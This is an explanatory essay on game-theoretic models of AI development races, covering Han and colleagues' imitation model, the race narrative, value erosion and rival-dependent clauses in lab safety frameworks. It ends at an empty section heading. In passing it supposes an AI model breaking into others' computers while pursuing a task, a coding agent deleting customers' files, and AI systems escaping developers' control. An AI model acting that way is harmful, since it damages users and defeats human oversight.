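# When AI Development Races Need Regulation: Equal Competitors, Speed and Safety in Game-Theoretic Models

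## What an AI development race is and how games model it

An AI development race is a competition between companies or countries to be the first to build a more capable artificial intelligence system. The first to succeed earns far more than the second. Safety work takes time, so a developer who does less of it can finish sooner. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when the pressure to do less safety work leads developers to an outcome they would all rather avoid, and when a government should step in.

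Suppose two labs have each just finished training a model of about the same ability. Each can release its model now or spend three more months testing it. Testing might reveal a serious fault, such as a tendency to break into other people's computers while pursuing a task, and a lab that catches the fault early avoids the damage, the lawsuits and the loss of trust. But a lab that tests loses three months of sales and, if its rival releases at once, the customers who sign up with the rival and stay there. The size of this loss depends heavily on the rival's choice. If the rival tests too, much of the loss disappears, because neither lab falls behind.

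Labs faced choices of this kind in the autumn of 2026. On September 28 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Its rival Anthropic released a mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same day (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, Yicai). Two months later Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart (excerpted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Caution may be less of a disadvantage than that suggests, though, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits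 pause on the release of its next AI model*).

### Two games that look alike

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A lab's payoff might be its expected profit, taking into account the chance of a disaster. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. When both players' choices are best responses to each other, game theorists call the pair an equilibrium. Neither player can gain by changing course alone, but the outcome need not be good for either of them.

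The table gives Lab A's payoffs in two versions of the testing decision; Lab B's payoffs mirror them. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the logic.

| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 | 4 |
| A skips testing, B tests | 4 | 3 |
| Both skip testing | 2 | 2 |
| A tests, B skips testing | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, skipping is A's best response whatever B does. By skipping, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 0 if B skips. The only equilibrium is that both skip and get 2, although both would get 3 if both tested. The coordination game is also called the "stag hunt", after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together. In this game, skipping is the best response only if the other lab skips too. Both testing and both skipping are equilibria, and the labs can get stuck in the worse one simply because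 neither trusts the other.

The columns differ only in whether a three-month lead over a careful rival is worth the risk of releasing an untested model, but the two games need quite different remedies. In the coordination game, a lab needs assurance that its rival will test. With these numbers, it should test if it thinks the chance of that is above two in three, so inspections or a credible public promise may be enough. Once both labs test, neither has a reason to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise does nothing, because a lab that is certain its rival will test still does better by skipping, so the payoffs themselves have to change. A fine of more than 2 for skipping makes testing the best response in every case. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where the labs still need assurance.

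Writers on AI disagree about which game the race resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI systems, models capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people who favour racing overrate the prize and underrate the dangers, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, the 4 in the table is too high and the dilemma comes from a mistake about the payoffs.

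A race may also involve no dilemma. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both skip precautions get 2 points each in a single round, while two careful players get 1 each. Skipping precautions is each player's best response and also better for the pair, a structure game theorists call Deadlock. But risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who never are can expect 68 multiplied by the chance that no disaster wipes out their gains. The careful pair does better if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent (9 divided by 68). Below that, a rule forcing both players to be careful would leave them worse off.

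### Developers who copy success

In ordinary game theory, players reason their way to a best response. Much of the work on AI races instead uses evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to explain contests between animals. A strategy spreads among animals because those that use it leave more offspring, and among firms because others copy whoever does well.

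Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked with a population of 100 imaginary developers. Each one follows a fixed strategy, such as always taking precautions or never taking them, and its success is its average payoff against the others. From time to time one developer, A, compares itself with another, B, and switches to B's strategy with the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(payoff of B − payoff of A))).

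The number β sets how strongly differences in earnings affect whom developers copy. At β = 0, a developer copies a rival with a probability of one half, whatever either earns. At β = 0.1, which Han and colleagues often used, a developer copies a rival who earns 10 more with a probability of 73 percent, and one who earns 10 less with a probability of 27 percent. When β is large, developers almost always copy more successful rivals and almost never copy less successful ones.

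Copying alone would eventually leave every developer with the same strategy, and nothing could change after that. So the model lets a developer occasionally try a different strategy, by mistake or as an experiment. It assumes this happens rarely enough that the new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. (If β is 0, a new strategy that starts with one developer in 100 takes over one time in a hundred.) Over a long time the population moves back and forth between all careful and all careless, and the modellers calculate the share of time it spends in each state and use that as their prediction.

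This settles a matter that the coordination game left open, namely which of the two equilibria to expect. With the payoffs in the table, testing is the more profitable strategy only while more than two thirds of developers test. A few skippers in a careful population have to grow, by luck, to about a third of it before copying starts to work in their favour. A few careful developers among skippers have to reach two thirds, which is much harder. Skipping is therefore risk-dominant: it takes over a population of testers more easily than testing takes over a population of skippers. In a large population there is a quick check. Strategy X is risk-dominant over strategy Y when

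(X against X) + (X against Y) > (Y against X) + (Y against Y),

where each bracket is the payoff to the strategy that comes first in it. The inequality amounts to asking which strategy earns more when the population is split half and half. For testing the sum is 4 + 0, for skipping it is 3 + 2, and skipping wins. Imitators would spend most of their time in a state that pays 2, with one that pays 4 open to them, and no prisoner's dilemma is needed to keep them there.

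One attraction of modelling firms this way is that it assumes little about them. A developer only has to notice who is doing well, without knowing its rivals' payoffs or working out an equilibrium. The model also follows change over time. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out this programme in 2019 in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, and objected that an earlier model of AI racing (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) did not consider how teams might adapt their strategies. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, adds the practical reason that anyone who wants to avoid both over-regulation and neglect first has to understand how the competition could unfold.

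The largest omission is foresight. An imitator looks at who is earning more now without considering how a rival will respond to its next move, and it cannot slow down in the hope that others will follow. Real executives at least say they think ahead in this way. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei describing Anthropic's approach as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to bring the rest of the industry along. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds its model around foresight. Its two firms watch each other's progress and continuously adjust their speed, and over a middle range of risk both all-out racing and mutual restraint are equilibria.

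Imitation could favour carelessness more in the real world than it does in the model. The payoffs that imitators compare in the model are already averaged over the risk of disaster, so developers respond to a danger that may not yet have struck anyone. Real firms mostly see one another's sales and releases, so if a disaster is rare and very large, a careless firm will look worth copying until the disaster happens. The model also has a hundred developers, far more than the handful of companies at the frontier of AI, where one company's decision can change the whole contest.

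### Three meanings of "homogeneous"

Modellers often describe the competitors in a race as homogeneous, meaning alike, but the word covers three different assumptions.

*Equal resources* means developers have the same costs, talent and computing power, and gain the same speed from skipping precautions, so swapping any two of them would not change the game.

*Equal position in the web of competition* means that every developer competes with every other on the same terms. Modellers call such a population well-mixed. The alternative is a network, in which some developers face many rivals and others only a few.

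*The same menu of choices* means that every developer picks from the same strategies. These might be only "safe" and "unsafe", or they might include conditional rules, such as staying safe for as long as the rival does.

Competitors can be alike in some ways and differ in others. Two labs with identical budgets may occupy very different positions if one sells to everybody and the other only to hospitals, while labs that compete for the same customers may have very unequal computing power. A company whose licence forbids it to release an untested model has fewer options than its rivals, however rich it is. The basic model of Han and colleagues is homogeneous in position, resources and available options. A later result about networks relaxes only equal position, so it does not show what happens when one lab has ten times the chips of another. The 2019 research agenda of Han and colleagues listed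 unequal development capacities as an open question.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists studied such races decades before anyone applied the models to AI. In *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms each pay for research up front, and the first to make the discovery takes the whole prize. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but never certain. A firm's chance of being first is its own rate of discovery divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. When a firm spends more, part of the chance it gains is taken from its rivals, and it does not count their loss. Each firm therefore spends more than would be best for the firms as a group. Loury also found that when more firms enter, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner.

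Four years later Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that this is hardly a race, since past research doesn't affect a firm's present chances and no firm can pull ahead. When they let experience accumulate, the results depended on whether a firm that is behind can overtake the leader. If it can't, even a tiny head start can make it give up at once, and the leader carries on alone. If it can, through a lucky breakthrough or because the leader sees its work only after a delay, firms that are nearly level compete hard. Even in these early models, competition depended on how close the firms were and how well they could see each other's work.

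The patent models include no catastrophe, so the worst that can happen to a firm is that it wastes money. In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the risk of catastrophe by modelling teams that skimp on safety to finish first. Han and colleagues then modelled the race in a population of imitators, and by 2026 economists had returned to the subject with models of firms that plan ahead.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why a lab's own interest might differ from the common interest. The first is the contest Loury described, in which a lab that arrives earlier wins a bigger share of the prize at its rivals' expense, but the shares don't change if all the labs speed up together. The second is shared danger. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab weighs only its own part of the loss. With three equal labs, each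 one therefore takes into account only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

The question is when private choices diverge from what is best for all, where "all" covers only the developers. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. Gan uses the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out benefits to customers and losses to everybody else. A race can therefore do well by these measures and still be bad for the public.

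Even on the narrower measure, AI development races do not always need regulation. Han and colleagues found that private and collective interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and speed. Outside them, a rule against unsafe work either changes nothing or destroys value. A regulator would need to know roughly how long the race will last, how likely a disaster is if developers skip precautions, and how much speed they gain by skipping them. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, concedes that data on the risks and gains are usually missing early in a technology's development, when a rule could do the most to shape it.

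## The race narrative and the loss of values under competition

Developers know little more than regulators about the risks and gains of a race, so they act on what they believe about it. The race narrative is the belief, true or not, that AI developers are in a contest where coming second means losing. In the 2020 published version of their paper, Han and colleagues point out that the consequences of this belief can be enough to make the race real. They draw on the Thomas theorem, a principle of sociology that William Isaac Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas put forward in 1928. It holds that people act on how they see a situation, so even a false view of it has real effects. In a bank run, for example, depositors who wrongly think their bank is about to fail withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

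### How a belief in a race can start one

The coordination game from the previous section, in which each lab does best to test as long as the other does, shows how this could happen. Suppose Lab A's managers hear that everyone else is rushing, fear missing out, and lower their estimate of the chance that Lab B will test to 60 percent. Testing is the better bet only if that chance is above two in three, so A skips it. B had planned to test, but it learns that A is releasing early and skips testing too, since testing alone would earn it nothing. A's managers see B's untested release and conclude that they were right about B. Both labs end up with 2 instead of 4 because A's first estimate was too low.

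The loop depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, A skips even when it is certain that B will test, so a false belief about B's plans doesn't affect A's choice. But A can also overestimate the prize. If its managers think a three-month lead will decide the market for good, the payoff of 3 for skipping while B tests may look to them like a 5, more than the 4 for testing together. They would then mistake a coordination game for a prisoner's dilemma. Letting A inspect B's work would correct a false belief about B's plans, but not an exaggerated idea of what a lead is worth.

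Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe the same loop between countries. When one country invests more in AI to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more too, and each round gives both sides more evidence that the race is real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

Direct evidence for the loop is thin. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports one anecdote from the policy researcher Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This illustrates the step in the loop where one side's talk weakens the other side's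 caution, but it is a single second-hand remark. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a laboratory study, lists fear of falling behind among the causes of unsafe choices.

Han and colleagues give the Thomas theorem, which holds that situations people define as real have real consequences, as their reason for studying the race. Their model does not include the process by which believing in a race can create one. Its developers copy whoever earns more and hold no beliefs about their rivals that could be false, and the model takes the race's payoffs as given.

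### Dangers of the talk and dangers of the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, a distinction on which much of the later debate relies. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful deliberation and consultation look like obstacles, and it may set off a real race. An actual race adds the temptation to cut corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They also see winning as a danger, because it would concentrate power in the winner's hands.

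They thought the talk of a race had some basis. Companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they also thought researchers could influence how people framed AI development, and they looked for framings that would encourage cooperation.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) extends their argument, claiming that the race makes technical precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". That may be true, but the two cases need different remedies. Better information about rivals might end a race based on a misunderstanding. If labs understand each other perfectly and still gain by skipping tests, their payoffs need to change.

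Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. By then the story was that the United States and China were racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that whoever got there first would gain a lasting strategic advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this a dangerous fiction, partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

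Much of the evidence is set out in the Transformer article, whose author has also written a longer paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state AGI project would require. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their US competitors. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

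This is good evidence about China's published plans and visible spending, but it can't rule out a secret programme or a change of policy, and it comes from people who were already critics of the narrative. It does show that American policymakers who speak of a Chinese sprint to AGI are claiming much more than the public record supports.

Transformer also traces who has used the race narrative, and when. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and said OpenAI would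 need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. The statements are mostly on record, but the motives are the critics' inference, and someone who profits from warning about China may also sincerely fear it.

### One race, several, or none

People who deny that there is an AI race may be denying different things. Arbel and Tokson deny that the race has a finish line. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but military AI has no such endpoint, and a temporary lead brings lasting victory only to a country prepared to use it to disable its rival. They also argue that knowledge spreads to competitors. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its followers too. OpenAI overtook Google using an architecture that Google had published in 2017. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model,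 in September 2024, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

If Arbel and Tokson are right, coming first is worth less than racers suppose, but they admit exceptions. A few countries and firms have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those depend on industrial capacity and craft knowledge that are hard to copy. The largest possible exception is AI that improves itself, which could let a small lead grow very quickly. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because returns to technological effort usually diminish and because competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. This is the least secure part of their case, because it relies on the experience of human researchers to predict what happens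 when AI does the research.

*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, disputes that there is a single AI race. American companies lead in the most capable models and control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies control about 10 percent. China could still lead in spreading cheap models worldwide or in putting AI into factories and machines. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also dispute that two superpowers are in a zero-sum arms race. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, agrees that there is more than one race but holds that in the contest between the United States and China, whoever finishes first wins.

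*AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but that this doesn't show going fast is their best selfish move. Unless it is, they can't argue that rivals are bound to race or that coordination is hopeless. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that supporters of racing neglect the alternatives.

Even if Beijing has no plan to build AGI, the race among American companies remains. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers and are months apart. The absence of a finish line also complicates the case that critics of the race narrative make for more regulation. Han and colleagues model a contest in which earnings along the way matter more than a final prize as a long race, and they find that developers in such a race are, under some conditions, too cautious for their own collective good.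 The model counts only the developers' welfare, so it does not refute Arbel and Tokson. But critics need separate arguments for the claims that there is no race to win and that developers will take too many risks.

### Value erosion

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, generalises from the race to build AI. If safety work reduces a developer's performance and competition is intense, the developer is under pressure to cut corners on safety. The same reasoning applies to anything else people value that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Dafoe calls this value erosion, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. His 2018 research agenda described the mechanism as a steep trade-off that each actor faces repeatedly, between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting to the competition to gain wealth and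 power.

Values can erode in two ways, both of which Dafoe mentions in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A group with an advantage either forces the others to adopt its ways or takes over their resources. Only the first requires somebody to decide to give up a value. In an invented example, careful firms start with nine tenths of an industry and double in size every year, while careless firms start with one tenth and triple. After ten years the careless firms have more than 86 percent of the industry, although no firm has changed its policy. Dafoe therefore counts erosion among the structural risks of technology, where it is hard to point to one person whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm.

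In this account, competition leads to the erosion of values. Recent models usually describe the same sequence. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model in which firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first, and intense competition can make the race riskier.

In *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues put the steps in a different order. They write that the benefits of being first may lead developers to disregard safety, "engendering a race narrative among firms and stakeholders due to value erosion". Their longer paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), has the same order but doesn't use the term "value erosion". The order may just be loose phrasing in an abstract. Their model has fixed payoffs and no narrative,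 so the simulations can't support either order.

The order still matters because the accounts predict different things. If competition erodes values, firms should test less after a strong rival appears and more again once they are comfortably ahead, regardless of what anyone says about races. If the erosion of values causes the race narrative, firms should cut corners first and then talk about their rivals to explain or excuse it, even when competition is no fiercer than before. Rules that stopped the corner-cutting would then also reduce the talk. The Thomas theorem predicts that the talk comes first, with no change in what rivals are doing, and that firms then test less.

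All of these could operate at once and reinforce each other. Nobody seems to have compared the dates of race talk, rival releases and testing times across companies, which would be the obvious way to check. The episodes in the Transformer article suggest another origin for the narrative, since they cluster around times when a company faced a new rule or wanted public money.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

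Companies have written down some of what they would do if a rival were careless. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

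The clause would let OpenAI be only slightly safer than the worst lab in the world, provided OpenAI judged that the overall risk hardly rose, but it does not commit OpenAI to lowering anything. Two of its conditions matter for the loop described earlier. The first is that OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, so rumour and fear are not enough, and Lab A's mistaken estimate would not have triggered the clause. The second is a promise to stay stricter than the careless lab, and two labs that both make this promise can't drag each other below that lab's level. The clause is weakest against a developer who has made no promise at all, because one reckless release could loosen the rules of every lab with such a clause.

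Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, has made more allowance for rivals' conduct with each major revision. The first version, in September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, in October 2024, extended the exception to any case where another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk, and it would press the US government to regulate. Since a forecast about a rival could be enough to trigger this exception, fear could influence the decision more easily than under OpenAI's test.

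In Version 3, released in February 2026, Anthropic began to separate the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Time magazine reported the revision as Anthropic dropping its main safety pledge. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company itself thus linked its safety rules to competition, though it is unclear whether the old pledge would ever have stopped a training run.

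Google DeepMind makes a similar reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers use them, so whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

The argument these companies share, that one more careless lab adds little risk, is sound for some dangers and poor for others. Terrorists who want to use a model to make a weapon need only one unguarded model, so a second of the same ability helps them little. But if each careless developer has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its system, a second one raises the chance of at least one escape from 10 percent to 19 percent, almost as much as the first one added. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards against misuse when a rival does may therefore be reasonable, but the same clause applied to loss of control could nearly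 double the danger.

### Shorter tests

Written rules may matter less than the time people have to carry them out. In the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Criddle (2025) reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's new models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a successor to o1. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI fit safety tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a launch date.

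OpenAI disputed the conclusion, saying that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o and that automated tests had since made its evaluations more efficient. Automation makes the comparison difficult, because a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual work. But automated tests can't replace the months in which people find dangers that nobody thought to test for.

The reports give stronger evidence that testing periods shrank than that competition was the reason. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competitive pressure, and they were close enough to know. OpenAI also launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition played a part. But a company with no rivals might still hurry to please investors or to start earning back the cost of training. If competition was the reason, we would expect OpenAI to have tested for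 longer when it was well ahead. It did spend six months testing GPT-4, when few competitors were close, but that is only one case.

### When safety sells

Competition can also promote safety. Many parents pay more for a safer car seat, and carmakers advertise their crash-test results. Dafoe's argument requires that upholding a value makes a competitor less competitive, which may not be true of safety where customers will pay for it. Anthropic calls its version of this a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice, customers and recruits reward it, and rivals copy it. The imitators in the model of Han and colleagues would also copy a rewarded safety practice, since they copy whatever brings a higher payoff.

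Anthropic's best example is the spread of safety frameworks. It published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Imitation is only part of the explanation, because governments were also asking companies for such documents at the time. The frameworks that spread also included the exceptions for careless rivals. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 are better evidence, because the companies lost time and Anthropic's shares still rose. However, the calls that year for labs to slow down together suggest that their leaders did not trust the market alone to reward caution.

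Competition should improve reliability faster than it improves protection against rare disasters, because customers can only reward what they notice. A lab gains business by preventing its coding agent from deleting customers' files, since they notice when that happens. But customers cannot tell whether a lab skipped testing whether its model would help someone build biological weapons, and most of them would be served just as well if it had.

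Liability could fill part of the gap. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a policy of racing, ordinary competition would leave developers time to test their systems, "if only to avoid liability". In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a fine that a lab was sure to pay for skipping tests had to exceed 2 to make testing the better choice in every case. Damages have to be larger, because a lab pays them only after an accident. If skipping leads to an accident one time in ten, and courts always find the lab responsible, the damages have to exceed 20, ten times the most that the lab could gain by skipping. Damages of that size may be realistic for a leaked database. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the most it could lose in a lawsuit is less than the harm from a catastrophe larger than that.

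## The basic model of equal developers choosing between safe and fast work

In the tables above, two labs decide once whether to test, and their payoffs are made-up numbers. Han and colleagues instead model a race of many rounds and calculate the payoffs from quantities that a regulator could at least try to estimate, such as the cost of precautions and the time a developer saves by skipping them. They can then work out which values of these quantities lead developers who copy their more successful competitors to the outcome with lower payoffs.

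Two developers race to dominate some area of AI. A developer that takes every precaution pays a cost of c per round and finishes in W rounds. A developer that skips them avoids that cost and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. If W = 100 and s = 1.5, it finishes in about 67 rounds.

In each round, the two developers sell products in a market worth b, which they divide in proportion to their speeds. At s = 1.5, an unsafe developer takes 60 percent of the market when its rival is safe. The first developer to finish also wins a prize, B, which the two share if they finish together.

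Skipping precautions is risky in two ways. In each round, there is a probability p_fo that somebody discovers the unsafe work. The developer then sells nothing in that round, and a rival that escapes detection gets the whole market. The second risk is the disaster risk, p_r, the probability that a developer that always skips precautions suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. This risk is proportional to how often the developer skips precautions, so skipping them in half of the rounds carries half the risk.

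Developers in the model have three strategies. An always-safe developer takes precautions in every round, and an always-unsafe one never does. A conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round, then copies its rival's previous move. The first two strategies are enough to explain what happens in a short race.

### Payoffs in a race of 100 rounds

A developer's payoff is its average earnings per round. For each pairing, the table gives the formula for the payoff of the developer named first and its value in an example race from Han and colleagues, where B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1, p_fo = 0.5, s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6.

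| Pairing | Average payoff per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)] | 60.5 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²) × b/2] | 30.6 |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Each also gets 2 per round from its half of the market and loses 1 to precautions, for a total of 51 per round.

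An unsafe developer that faces a safe one wins the whole 10,000 prize in 67 rounds, or 150 per round, and earns another 1.2 per round from the market. But a disaster wipes out these gains 60 percent of the time, so its average payoff is 40 percent of 151.2, or 60.5 per round. The safe developer never wins the prize. It receives the whole market in the half of the rounds when the unsafe developer's work is discovered and 1.6 in the other half, which leaves an average of 1.8 per round after the cost of precautions. Two unsafe developers also finish early but share the prize, which is worth 75 per round to each. With market earnings of 1.5 each and the same risk of disaster, they average 30.6 each per round.

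This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gets a higher payoff by skipping precautions whether its rival is safe (60.5 instead of 51) or unsafe (30.6 instead of 1.8), but if both skip them, each gets 30.6 instead of the 51 they would get if both were safe.

Under imitation, the population also spends practically all its time unsafe. If one developer in a safe population of 100 starts skipping precautions, it earns about 10 more per round than the others, so most of those that compare themselves with it copy it. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones earns about 29 less than they do, and at β = 0.1 it switches to unsafe work 95 percent of the time when it compares itself with one of them.

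### Three zones in a short race

In a short race, the prize spread over the rounds, B/W, is much larger than the market, b. In the example, B/W is 100 and b is 4. The market and the cost of precautions then hardly matter, so the payoffs can be simplified and measured in units of B/W. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r)s against a safe one, who gets nothing, and (1 − p_r)s/2 against another unsafe one.

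Developers are better off if everyone is safe when 1/2 is more than (1 − p_r)s/2. Rearranged, the condition is

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which strategy spreads, add up each strategy's payoffs against both kinds of rival, as in the test for risk dominance. Safe work gets 1/2 + 0. Unsafe work gets (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, or three halves of (1 − p_r)s. Safe work is therefore risk-dominant only when

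p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe work spreads and also pays developers best. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where safe work spreads and pays them best. In the dilemma zone between the thresholds, unsafe work spreads even though all developers would earn more if all were safe. The next table repeats the example at four levels of risk. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets 1.8 at every level.

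| Disaster risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121.0 | 61.2 | Innovation |
| 0.6 | 51 | 60.5 | 30.6 | Dilemma |
| 0.7 | 51 | 45.4 | 23.0 | Dilemma |
| 0.8 | 51 | 30.2 | 15.3 | Compliance |

At a risk of 0.6, a rule that made everyone take precautions would raise each developer's earnings from 30.6 to 51. At 0.8 the same rule would change almost nothing, because developers already take precautions, and at 0.2 it would reduce their earnings by a sixth. Han and colleagues therefore claim that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. They add that in the other two zones, encouraging developers towards the choice they would eventually make may still help if they are slow to copy success.

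A larger speed advantage moves the dilemma zone to higher risks and makes it narrower. At s = 3 the zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89. At s = 1.1, where skipping precautions makes a developer only 10 percent faster, it runs from 0.09 to 0.70. The zone is wider when the speed advantage is small because more of the gain from skipping precautions then comes at the rival's expense. A developer that is 10 percent faster than its rival takes the entire prize, but two developers that both speed up by 10 percent only get the same prize slightly sooner.

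### Two games inside the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues treat the dilemma zone as one region, but their payoffs produce two different games there. Against a safe rival, a developer gets 1/2 by being safe and (1 − p_r)s by skipping precautions, again in units of B/W. The two are equal when

p_r = 1 − 1/(2s),

which is about 0.67 at s = 1.5. Below that, skipping precautions is the best response to everything and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, being safe is the best response to a safe rival, so the race is a coordination game.

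In the row for a risk of 0.7, a developer whose rival works safely gets 51 by also working safely and 45.4 by skipping precautions. If the rival skips precautions, the developer gets 1.8 by working safely and 23 by skipping them too. Safe work gives the higher payoff only while at least 79 percent of developers practise it, so the population still spends most of its time unsafe, even though no developer gains by being the first to skip precautions.

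The line at 0.67 matters to a regulator nearly as much as the edges of the zone. Inspections might be enough at a risk of 0.7, but at 0.6 a developer that knows its rival is safe still gains 9.5 per round by cheating, so inspections would work only with a penalty of at least that size.

### Long races and too much caution

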